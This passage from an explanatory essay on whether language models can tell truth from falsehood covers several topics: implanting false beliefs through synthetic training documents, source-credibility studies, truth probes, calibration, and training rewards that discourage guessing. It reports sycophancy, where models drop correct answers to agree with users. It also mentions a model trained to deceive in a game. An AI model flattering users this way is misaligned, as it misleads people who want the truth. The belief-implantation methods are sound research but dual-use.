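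The researchers say a model believes a false fact if it treats the fact like genuine knowledge, and they tested for this in three ways. First, they gave the model tasks that required it to use the fact. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they challenged the belief by telling the model that it had just trained on something false and should rely on common sense, asking it to find the errors in a text that asserted the falsehood, or having a second model argue against the belief for four turns. Third, they used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to see whether the model represented the falsehood like a true statement.

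Most of the falsehoods survived these tests, and longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one case a Qwen model wrote that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F. The effect was much deeper than the one Tian and Rizoiu found with false capitals, which their models readily repeated but seldom used in the guessing game. Variety in the documents may explain much of the difference. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of one account, the models gave the false fact about as often when asked directly but used it much less in related tasks.

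Falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge were harder to implant. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied that law to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Subtler errors, such as a claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air, were easier to implant, as were false reports of recent events. The best predictor of how well a falsehood was implanted was the probability the original model gave to the false answer, which explained around 60 percent of the variation on most tests. Earlier training therefore offers some protection, but mainly against errors that few users would believe.

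The credibility of the cited source had almost no effect on whether models believed false claims. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their finished documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or nobody at all, and the three versions implanted the falsehoods equally well. Replacing technical language with lay terms weakened belief on some tests, though it also made many documents more generic. Consistency and directness mattered far more. When the researchers revised poor drafts to be consistent with the false account, or to state it more directly, belief rose substantially. Making the drafts more realistic had much less effect.

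For the bridge example, this suggests a w not far above 1. But none of the experiment's versions attributed the claim to a disreputable source, and the training mix contained no documents that argued for the truth. So the experiment shows that a famous name adds little to a falsehood told consistently in thousands of documents, but not how a model would treat an encyclopedia and a tabloid that disagreed throughout pretraining.

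Training a model on documents about a single false fact can also make it worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* when they asked 8-billion-parameter models trained this way whether various things, such as an invented "Ondari River", were real or fictional.

### When named sources disagree

A chatbot that searches the web also receives sources in its prompt, often with their names. To use them well, it has to judge how reliable each one is and then let that judgement affect its answer. Better information about sources would help a model that judges them poorly, but not one that judges them correctly and then ignores that judgement.

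Models rank broad categories of sources sensibly. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed on one detail about an invented person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Because the subjects and sources were fictional, the models could not have been recalling the right answer.

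Repetition overturned this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's, and the average preference shifted by 30 points. When the two tables came from different users, the shift was only slightly larger, at 34 points. But when Schuster and colleagues listed both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. The models were evidently responding to repeated text much more than to a second source. Instructing them to weigh credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training of one small model, combined with a similar instruction, removed up to 79 percent of the effect. The models had to choose one option without writing out any reasoning, so models that reason first may do better.

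Judging which news outlets are more reliable is harder. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the percentage of Americans who saw God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a real news outlet had given a figure, which was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked again. The 132 outlets had reliability scores based on several published ratings, so a model that used its sources well would have changed its answer more when the outlet had a higher score.

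The models hardly favoured reliable outlets. The correlation between an outlet's reliability and the size of the change was only 0.03 overall, and no model exceeded 0.06. The correlation with popularity was also small, at 0.07, but about twice as high. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards figures that were closer to the truth but no better at favouring reliable outlets, though the newest model tested, GPT-5, is more than a year old.

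Ashkinaze and colleagues then had the models rate each outlet before answering again, to separate misjudging outlets from failing to act on those judgments. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so the models judged outlets moderately well. The size of the changes in their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, compared with 1 for a model that followed its ratings exactly. Both failures were therefore substantial. Asking for a rating first raised the correlation between the size of the changes and the outlets' actual reliability to only 0.09, so most of the problem remained.

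*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) isolates the failure to use a correct judgement, because it states the source's reliability in the prompt. Two models answered multiple-choice questions after learning which option a predictor had chosen and how often that predictor was right. With four options, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives the correct change in the odds of the chosen option:

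$$\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

Here r is the probability that the predictor is right. When r is 25 percent, which is chance, the ratio is 1 and the advice should have no effect. When r is 0 percent, the ratio is 0, so a model should rule out the advised answer. Both models moved substantially towards the advised answer in both cases. They also moved further for a predictor that was right 1 percent of the time than for one right 5 percent of the time.

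The same failure can appear in a model's written reasoning. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), a model described a page from a fan fiction site as creative writing and "not a factual source", but still considered using it for examples. Reasoning models did better than others when a reliable source contradicted an unreliable one, but none consistently preferred the reliable one.

Models do use a track record when it is explicit and closely related to the question. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed six models a log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. On new forecasts, every model gave the better forecaster more credence, by 16 to 41 points out of 100. Five of the six also gave that villager more credence about the natural causes of local events, such as a summer fever, but hardly any more about spiritual causes. Limiting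 trust by subject is often sensible, since a good sports paper may be a poor guide to medicine. A single reliability score for each outlet, like the one Ashkinaze and colleagues used, therefore can't capture everything a model should take into account.

### How far learned trust could replace checking

Learned trust probably provides some of the benefit that supporters of scale expect from it. A model can learn from prediction alone that some sources are more trustworthy than others, and larger models have more knowledge to learn this from. Learned trust should work best against falsehoods that appear mainly in poor sources, on subjects where those sources often contradict better ones.

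Learning which sources to trust offers much less protection when respected sources repeat the error, because models are trained to agree with other text. If state media supply a large share of the text in a language, a model could learn to treat outlets that contradict them as unreliable. Knowing which sources to trust also can't give a model a person's birthday if no source mentions it. And since models often fail to act even on a correct rating of a source, better knowledge of sources would not by itself make their answers reliable.

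A more promising use of learned trust is to get more benefit from limited checking. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model on carefully vetted text marked as a reliable source. If the model then learned more from other documents with the same marker, checking a sample of a source's claims would affect how it learned from the rest. Someone would still have to check the sample, though not every page, and researchers have not yet shown that the effect is strong enough on real web text.

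## Whether a model can tell true from false

The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested rated news outlets moderately well but made little use of their own ratings. The same gap could exist for single statements, since a model might distinguish true ones from false ones internally without letting that affect what it writes. People who hold that language models can't separate fact from fiction may mean any of three things:

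- A model's internal states don't differ between true and false statements.
- Its confidence in an answer doesn't track whether the answer is right.
- Its assertions don't follow what it represents as true.

The strong argument for truth-checking is that a text predictor has no mechanism for telling truth from falsehood, and this argument depends on the claim about internal states. A model's confidence and what it asserts matter more for someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a chatbot's answers.

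### Reading truth from a model's activations

At every layer of its network, a model turns each token into a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each list holds 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a small separate program that reads a label off one such list. To train a probe for truth, researchers run labelled true and false statements through the model and record the activations at the end of each statement, where the network has had access to every word. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

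$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Here h is the list of activations, and σ is the S-shaped function from the curve for scholarly references. The model itself stays unchanged. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if it also sorts statements on other subjects.

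In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found directions in Meta's Llama 2 models that separate true statements from false ones. They trained probes only on comparisons of numbers, such as the false "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, these probes could tell true statements about the meanings of Spanish words from false ones with over 95 percent accuracy. Probes on larger models generalised better.

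A probe might separate true statements from false ones by detecting how probable the text is, which often goes together with truth. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated sentences, where probability is a poor guide to truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets of sentences like this, so the truth probes were detecting more than probability.

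They also changed the activations directly. Adding the truth direction to the activations for a false statement moved the 13-billion-parameter model's verdict 85 percent of the way to its verdict on true statements. Subtracting it from those for a true statement moved the verdict 97 percent of the way in the opposite direction. But a direction taken from the likely and unlikely text moved the verdicts 70 and 54 percent of the way, respectively, so part of the effect may come from something less specific than truth.

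Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using any labels. They gave a model each yes-or-no question with both answers attached and searched for a direction that made the two probabilities, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no", as consistent and as decisive as possible:

$$L = \left[p_+ - (1 - p_-)\right]^2 + \min(p_+,\,p_-)^2$$

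The first term is small when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second rules out giving 0.5 to everything. This method answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When a misleading prompt cut one model's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, the method's accuracy stayed above 80 percent. The activations evidently held information that the model wasn't using in its answers. Many of the questions were about whether a review was positive or what topic an article covered, so "truth" here includes more than facts about the world.

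Next-word training can produce such a signal by itself. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true ones, and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false, because recognising a false statement helped it predict that more would follow. The same incentive rewards a model for distinguishing reference works from forum posts.

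### What a probe may track instead of truth

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested earlier probes on a simple variation, negated statements. Probes that sorted scientific statements with 81 to 83 percent accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than chance, once the statements contained "not". Training on the original statements and on 550 negated ones about companies raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 percent. The label-free method, applied to pairs of sentences and their negations, mostly learned which sentence contained the "not".

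Better training data might fix that, but their conceptual objection is harder to answer. Researchers can only train a probe on statements they can label with certainty, and on those statements truth coincides with many other properties. A probe could learn "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" or "accepted by the scientific community", and score just as well. Replacing the labels with a consistency requirement doesn't help, because the probabilities that a sentence is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the consistency objective doesn't single out knowledge, and reports that methods without it perform about as well.

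Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe can be accurate without revealing anything like a belief. If your uncle's stock tips are always wrong, you can make good forecasts by reversing them. Those forecasts depend entirely on his tips, but they aren't his opinions, because he doesn't act on them. Likewise, a truth signal found by a probe counts as the model's own only if the model uses it. Their follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), requires a belief representation to be accurate and coherent, to work the same way across subjects, and to be used by the model.

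Even so, internal states differ between true and false statements, though it remains unclear what the difference consists of.

### How far probes generalise

Negation has become less of a problem as models have improved. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones. They did on none of six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for the post-trained Llama-3.1-70B. This supports the case for scale, since larger models seem to represent truth in a more general way.

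Some failures also depend on which layer a probe is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on such statements. But between the fourth and tenth layers they misclassified nearly every negated statement, and the same direction worked for both kinds only in the middle layers. Truth directions were much weaker for statements that take several steps to verify, such as a count of how many cities on a list are in Germany. A probe that works for recalled facts may therefore fail for conclusions that take several steps to reach.

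Two other studies measured generalisation by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. They also collected sycophantic answers, in which the model had switched from its original answer to one the user favoured.

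In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to catching hallucinations. They had three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters answer trivia questions, and trained slightly more complex, non-linear probes to detect which answers were right. An ordinary probe can rely on an answer's length or style instead of its correctness. To prevent this, the researchers attached the word "True" to one copy of each answer and "False" to another, and trained the probe to predict whether the attached word was correct.

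| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | One kind of true and false statement | The same kind | Above 0.95 |
| Ying and colleagues | One kind of true and false statement | Sycophantic answers | About 0.55 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Models' own trivia answers | More answers from the same quiz | 0.69–0.76 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Models' own trivia answers | A second question set, HaluEval | 0.68–0.74 |
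| Bhandari and colleagues | Models' own trivia answers | Questions on obscure subjects, PopQA | 0.57–0.68 |

The signal is strong for simple statements written by someone else, but weak for a small model's own answers about obscure subjects, where a warning would be most useful. The PopQA figures may be slightly inaccurate because the scoring counted requests for clarification as wrong answers. Larger models might do better.

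A model may still have the information when a probe fails to transfer. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their material, it did well on everything, including the sycophantic answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same point about probes that score below chance on a model trained to deceive in a game. The probes were still accurate in the middle layers and went wrong only in later ones.

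Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) report more pessimistic results in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Across 16 open models, common probing methods yielded no reliable direction that transferred, and sometimes did worse than asking the model directly. They also found a third signal, distinct from those for true and false. A probe with only two labels must label every statement true or false, even when the model has learned nothing about the subject.

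### How false training affects the signal

If the signal comes from training text, false text might weaken it. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an online post, describes a test of this on Llama 3 models. The author trained copies of each model on tens of thousands of documents asserting one absurd claim, then used a probe to score 40 simple statements that had nothing to do with it. The table gives results for the model with 8 billion parameters:

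| Further training | Average score of true statements | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic whose results depend on location | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Dialogues about booking trips | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.75 |

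Training on false facts narrowed the gap between true and false statements by 0.15 on average, and retraining the probe afterwards didn't restore it. The author concludes that exposure to falsehoods makes true and false statements harder to separate. However, a control trained on mathematics problems, with no false facts, narrowed the gap by 0.13. This weakens the conclusion, since some of the effect probably comes from narrow training on any unusual material. The 8-billion-parameter model also hadn't begun to represent falsehoods in general as true. False statements kept scores of 0.05 or less throughout, so the gap narrowed mainly because scores for true statements fell.

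### Whether confidence tracks correctness

The classic study of models' confidence in their answers is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to the word "True". Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and their assessments of their own open-ended answers were also informative. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. These predictions were fairly good, but they were less well calibrated on new kinds of question.

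Confidence tracked correctness in models most of which had only been pretrained, but post-training can weaken this link. In the GPT-4 measurements that Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after it. Calibration got clearly worse but did not collapse. These measurements concern the model's internal probabilities, which most users never see.

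Users see the confidence a model states in words, which tends to be less accurate than its internal estimate. When OpenAI introduced the SimpleQA test in 2024, it asked several of its models to state their confidence as a percentage. All of them overstated it, the larger ones less so. One possible reason is that stated confidence isn't based on the internal estimate. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction in a model's activations that predicts its accuracy is nearly at right angles to the direction behind its stated confidence. If so, a model can contain useful information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

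The internal signal also has weaknesses. *Not One Belief* trained a probe on a model's first answers and left the probe unchanged while a user replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. Such a probe may partly measure commitment to an answer. If so, it would be a poor check on a model that a user has just talked out of a correct answer.

Developers and users often measure a model's confidence by asking a question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested this measure by adding misleading context to 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. In one case, simulated peers agreed on the wrong mathematician as a former vice-president of the International Mathematical Union. Accuracy across all 995 questions fell from 100 to 33.8 percent.

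Xu and colleagues propose a broader measure that also covers related questions, such as others about the same mathematician's career:

$$S = p_0\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m}$$

Here p₀ is the share of attempts that answer the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding shares for m related questions, about eight on average. The researchers compared facts in the top and bottom 35 percent by this score, all of which the models had initially answered with perfect consistency. Under pressure from simulated peers, four models lost 11 to 19 points of accuracy on the high-scoring facts and 23 to 29 on the low-scoring ones.

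Isolated facts therefore seem more fragile than connected ones, which is consistent with Krestnikov's hint that models resist errors better when facts have to fit together. But computing the score requires the right answers. Without them, a user can check only whether a model's answers agree with each other, and a falsehood the model learned from thousands of varied documents may agree very well with its other answers.

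### The argument that chatbots are indifferent to truth

Even a model with a good internal signal and sensible confidence might not use either when it makes a statement. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that chatbots have no concern for truth at all. They take the word from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who need to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care either way. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

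1. A statement is bullshit if the speaker produces it without concern for whether it is true.
2. Developers design language models to produce text that looks like human writing, and this goal doesn't require the text to be true.
3. So a chatbot produces its statements without concern for their truth, including the ones that turn out right.
4. Its statements are therefore bullshit.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces "soft bullshit", which is speech made without concern for truth but not necessarily with any intention to mislead. The paper also suggests that the output may be "hard bullshit", which does involve such an intention, because ChatGPT's designers made it appear to care about truth. It objects to the word "hallucination" because the word suggests that the model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, whereas the same process produces its right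 and wrong answers.

The argument is weakest where it moves from step 2 to step 3, from what a system is for to how it works. In reply to an earlier version of the argument in *Stochastic Parrots*, Levinstein and Herrmann hold that tracking the truth often helps a system achieve other goals, so whether a text predictor does it is an empirical question. A company that cares only about profit, for example, still keeps an accurate count of its stock. Goldstein and Levinstein, in the journal Philosophy of AI, likewise deny that a model trained to predict the next word must therefore lack a representation of the world. The probe results support them, since prediction did lead models to represent something close to truth.

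Hicks and his co-authors could answer that representing the truth isn't the same as caring about it, and some evidence supports them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 play historical figures such as Darwin. With only a prompt, it answered every question about its identity in character and readily asserted what people of the period believed, but its internal truth signal hardly moved. Further training on 300 answers in character raised the signal for period falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. When the researchers challenged the trained model on these claims, it defended them only 14 percent of the time.

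A model that says false things while playing a role the user asked for isn't bullshitting. Sycophancy is more troubling, because the user wants the truth and gets agreement. Post-training may make it harder to detect. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths picked out sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. They also found that pushing activations along the most general truth direction slightly lowered the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. This is in tension with the earlier results on Llama 2 and suggests that models may represent truth in general without relying on it.

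Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out, however, that a prompt can change what a model represents as true, so that an apparent lie is an honest answer in its new context. In the sycophancy test, the user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, before giving an answer. A model that switches to the user's answer may be flattering the user or treating the doctorate as evidence.

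Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog, offers a different description in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026). According to *Worth Reading* (2026), a short blog post, he argues that models guess because training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones. The post treats "shameless guesses" and "bullshit" as the same thing, but they differ, because a student who guesses in an exam is trying to be right and uses whatever they know to improve the odds.

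The claim about penalties is slightly imprecise, since pretraining does penalise wrong guesses, but less heavily than a refusal to guess, as in the birthday example. When models answer factual questions, they are still better described as guessing than as indifferent to the truth, because their confidence is some indication of whether they are right. Indifference fits better when a role or a user's opinion conflicts with the facts.

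### Belief, knowledge and fact

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a widely reported study by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues in Nature Machine Intelligence, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. Some tasks asked whether a statement was true, and others asked what someone believed or knew, using both true and false statements.

The most striking failures came when a user stated a false belief. If someone writes that they believe people use only ten percent of their brains, and then asks whether they believe it, the right answer is yes. GPT-4o got 98.2 percent of such questions right when the belief was true and 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek-R1 fell from over 90 percent to 14.4. Models did much better when the false belief belonged to somebody else:

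| Models | False belief of the user | False belief of another person |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 52.5% | 79% |
| Newer | 62.6% | 95% |

These questions test whether a model attributes beliefs correctly, which is a different skill from telling true statements from false ones. A model that answers "no" only when the belief is false must have some way of detecting the falsehood. Its mistake is to answer whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. That is a real fault in, for example, a chatbot that talks to patients about their fears, but it is poor evidence that models can't recognise falsehoods. On tasks that asked directly whether a statement was true, the newer models were right about 91 percent of the time.

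Suzgun and colleagues also report that most models lacked a firm understanding of the rule that a person can know something only if it is true. This finding is closer to the dispute, though it concerns the meaning of the word "know". The study's "newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later ones, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

### When most of the web is wrong

According to a common explanation of flight, air passing over a wing speeds up so that it meets the air passing underneath at the back edge. Specialists in aerodynamics know that the upper air gets there first. If most web pages on the subject give the wrong explanation, a model's internal signal could match either the specialists' view or the majority's.

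Existing probes weren't built to answer this. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that their results can't separate truth from a related property such as "commonly believed". On Ravfogel and colleagues' account, whether a model represents a falsehood as true should depend on how accurate the surrounding text is. The model would tend to represent the mistake about wings as true if it appeared in otherwise accurate schoolbooks. It could represent a falsehood as false if it appeared mainly on pages full of other errors, even if those pages were in the majority.

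Some evidence suggests that the signal responds to what text asserts. Slocum and colleagues implanted falsehoods that a probe often could not distinguish from genuine knowledge. However, none of their documents included arguments for the truth, which specialists do make on the real web.

The statements that Sturgeon and colleagues used are closer to the case of the wing, because they include errors that educated people once shared, such as the claim that a substance called the aether carries light. After the role-play training, these errors scored 0.43 in Llama 3.3, roughly halfway between the average false statement and the truths of the same period, which scored 0.86. The training had added only 0.05, so the errors must have scored about 0.38 in the original model. Old books that assert them may have raised their scores. Alternatively, the errors may be less obvious than the false statements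 that set the bottom of the scale, and the scores may reflect uncertainty.

A better test would use statements on which most web pages disagree with specialists, and would count how often each version appears in the training text. Someone would have to label the statements by checking them against evidence, because relying on the most common version on the web would get every label wrong.

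## Checking the text and the rewards used in training

During training, developers can check the documents a model learns from and the answers it gives in post-training. So far they have checked a great many answers for truth but very few documents. Most of the evidence on truth-checking during training therefore comes from scored answers, and the case for correcting the text rests mainly on inference.

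### Filtering, rewriting and checking claims

A quality filter judges how a page is written and is cheap to run. In 2024 Hugging Face released a more strictly filtered version of its FineWeb corpus. Its researchers had a language model rate about 450,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Running the classifier over all 15 trillion tokens took about 6,000 hours of processor time, or perhaps $15,000 at typical rental prices. The pages that passed contained 1.3 trillion tokens. Training small models on them raised scores from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions.

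Nobody in that process checked claims against evidence. The gain may come from better facts, or equally from removing junk that would have used up the models' capacity, as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies.

Rewriting takes more computing, because a language model has to generate a new version of every page. In 2024, Apple researchers used an open model to paraphrase web pages in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. Mixing the paraphrases with the original pages made training about three times faster, and raised accuracy on 13 question-answering tasks by about two percentage points for the same amount of computing. But a faithful paraphrase repeats any false claims in the original, so this result shows the value of clearer prose, not of checking facts.

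Claim-level checking splits a page into single statements and compares each with evidence. It is the only one of these methods that checks directly whether statements are true, and it is by far the most expensive. If FineWeb contains one checkable claim per 30 tokens, it contains 500 billion claims, and checking them at a tenth of a cent each would cost $500 million. Nobody appears to have done this for a full pretraining corpus, so its effect on a large model's accuracy is unknown.

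Even an accurate checker would remove a lot of true text. The medical checker built by Alber and colleagues caught about 92 percent of harmful passages. Suppose a checker flagged false claims at that rate and wrongly flagged 5 percent of true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, it would flag 46 false claims and about 48 true ones, so about half of what it deleted would be true. It would probably remove rare facts at the highest rate, because a reference source is least likely to include them.

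### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has proposed a much more ambitious correction. He announced it on 20 June 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). Musk wrote that xAI would use the next Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. His stated reason was that there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data".

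His complaint about the data is fair, but Grok learned most of its information from the same kind of data. If it corrects pages from memory, it adds no new evidence. It replaces each disputed answer with the one to which it assigns the highest probability, which has much the same effect as sampling at a low temperature. This helps when pages make different errors, but does harm when they repeat the same one.

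The bridge example shows how a checker's mistake turns into a consistent falsehood. Forty pages give the right opening date, and ten give each of six wrong ones. Suppose the rewriting model mistakenly changes a random half of the pages to one of the wrong dates. The right date is then left on 20 pages, and that wrong date appears on 55. Changing a random 24 of the 100 pages would be enough to put the wrong date ahead. Krestnikov's models preferred the truth over random errors but not over a consistent false rule, so a model trained on the rewritten pages would be unlikely to recover the right date.

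"Adding missing information" carries a different risk. If no page gives a person's birthday and Grok fills one in without consulting a record, it has hallucinated the date. The next model trained on that text absorbs the falsehood and may give the same date every time, so asking it twice would no longer expose the error.

The most visible product since then is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. It opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, many closely adapted from Wikipedia. At 4,000 tokens each, those articles would make up about 0.02 percent of a corpus the size of FineWeb. xAI doesn't seem to have published any comparison between a model trained on rewritten text and one trained on the originals, so the proposal's risks can't be weighed against any measured effect on accuracy.

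Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. According to Business Today (2025), Musk invited users to submit "divisive facts" for Grok's training, meaning politically incorrect statements that he considers true. The Decoder reports that earlier, in February 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's standing instructions so that it would ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and called it unauthorised.

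Any organisation that corrects a corpus has to make such decisions. For many claims this is not a great problem, because anyone can check a fact such as a bridge's opening date in newspapers from the time. But whether a politician spreads misinformation depends partly on definitions, and if a company decides the question by editing training text, readers have no original to compare with the correction.

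Mistakes in rewritten text would also be hard to reverse. In Tian and Rizoiu's capitals experiment, later training on true statements worked much better when the earlier training on false statements had included some true ones. A developer who wants to correct web pages would therefore do better to keep the original text and attach a verdict on its accuracy, much like a source marker.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

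Checking a model's answers is much easier than checking a corpus, because the developer can choose questions whose answers are already known. The result still depends on how the test scores questions the model leaves unanswered.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, it scores p points on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher average score whenever p is above zero, even if the model is guessing someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale and may still rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

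They propose a penalty for errors, stated openly in the question. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. On average, answering then earns

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, apparently a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) A model that is 90 percent likely to be right can expect 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points from answering. At 75 percent it breaks even, and at 60 percent it can expect to lose 0.6 points.

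Imagine a model facing 100 questions. On 50 of them its best answer is 95 percent likely to be right, on 20 it is 60 percent likely, and on 30 it is 10 percent likely. The table compares three policies this model could follow:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 62.5 | 37.5 | **62.5** | 25 | −50 |
| Skip the 10 percent group | 59.5 | 10.5 | 59.5 | **49** | 28 |
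| Answer only the 95 percent group | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 45 | **40** |

The model has the same knowledge in every row, but a different policy scores best under each rule. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the question. If a test doesn't state the threshold, a developer has to guess how cautious the model should be. They also doubt that extra tests for hallucination will change much while the best-known scoreboards keep rewarding guesses.

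### Training on verified answers

The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. In one common method, the model writes several replies to a question, and a program scores each by comparing it with a stored answer. Training then makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model answers a hard question ten times, saying "I don't know" five times, guessing right once and guessing wrong four times. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average score is 0.1. The right guess is 0.9 above that average, while each wrong guess and each "I don't know" is 0.1 below it, so training discourages an honest "I don't know" as much as a false answer. It also pushes the model towards guessing, because guesses average 0.2 and abstentions 0.

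With a penalty of 3 for wrong guesses, the average score falls to −1.1. Abstentions are now 1.1 above the average and wrong guesses 1.9 below it, so the model learns to abstain on questions like this one. Training still reinforces the right guess, but guesses score far worse on average than abstentions.

In 2025, researchers at Meta compared the two kinds of reward. Their method, TruthRL, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.5. Across four tests of factual knowledge, they reported 28.9 percent fewer hallucinations than with right-or-wrong rewards.

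Commercial models show a similar difference. Kalai and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's small reasoning models on SimpleQA in the company's explanation of their paper. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on the other 52 percent. Counting only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

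The two models differ in more than their rewards, so this comparison can't establish the cause. The newer model still guessed too much. Fewer than half of the answers it gave were right, so with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would have scored better by leaving the whole test blank.

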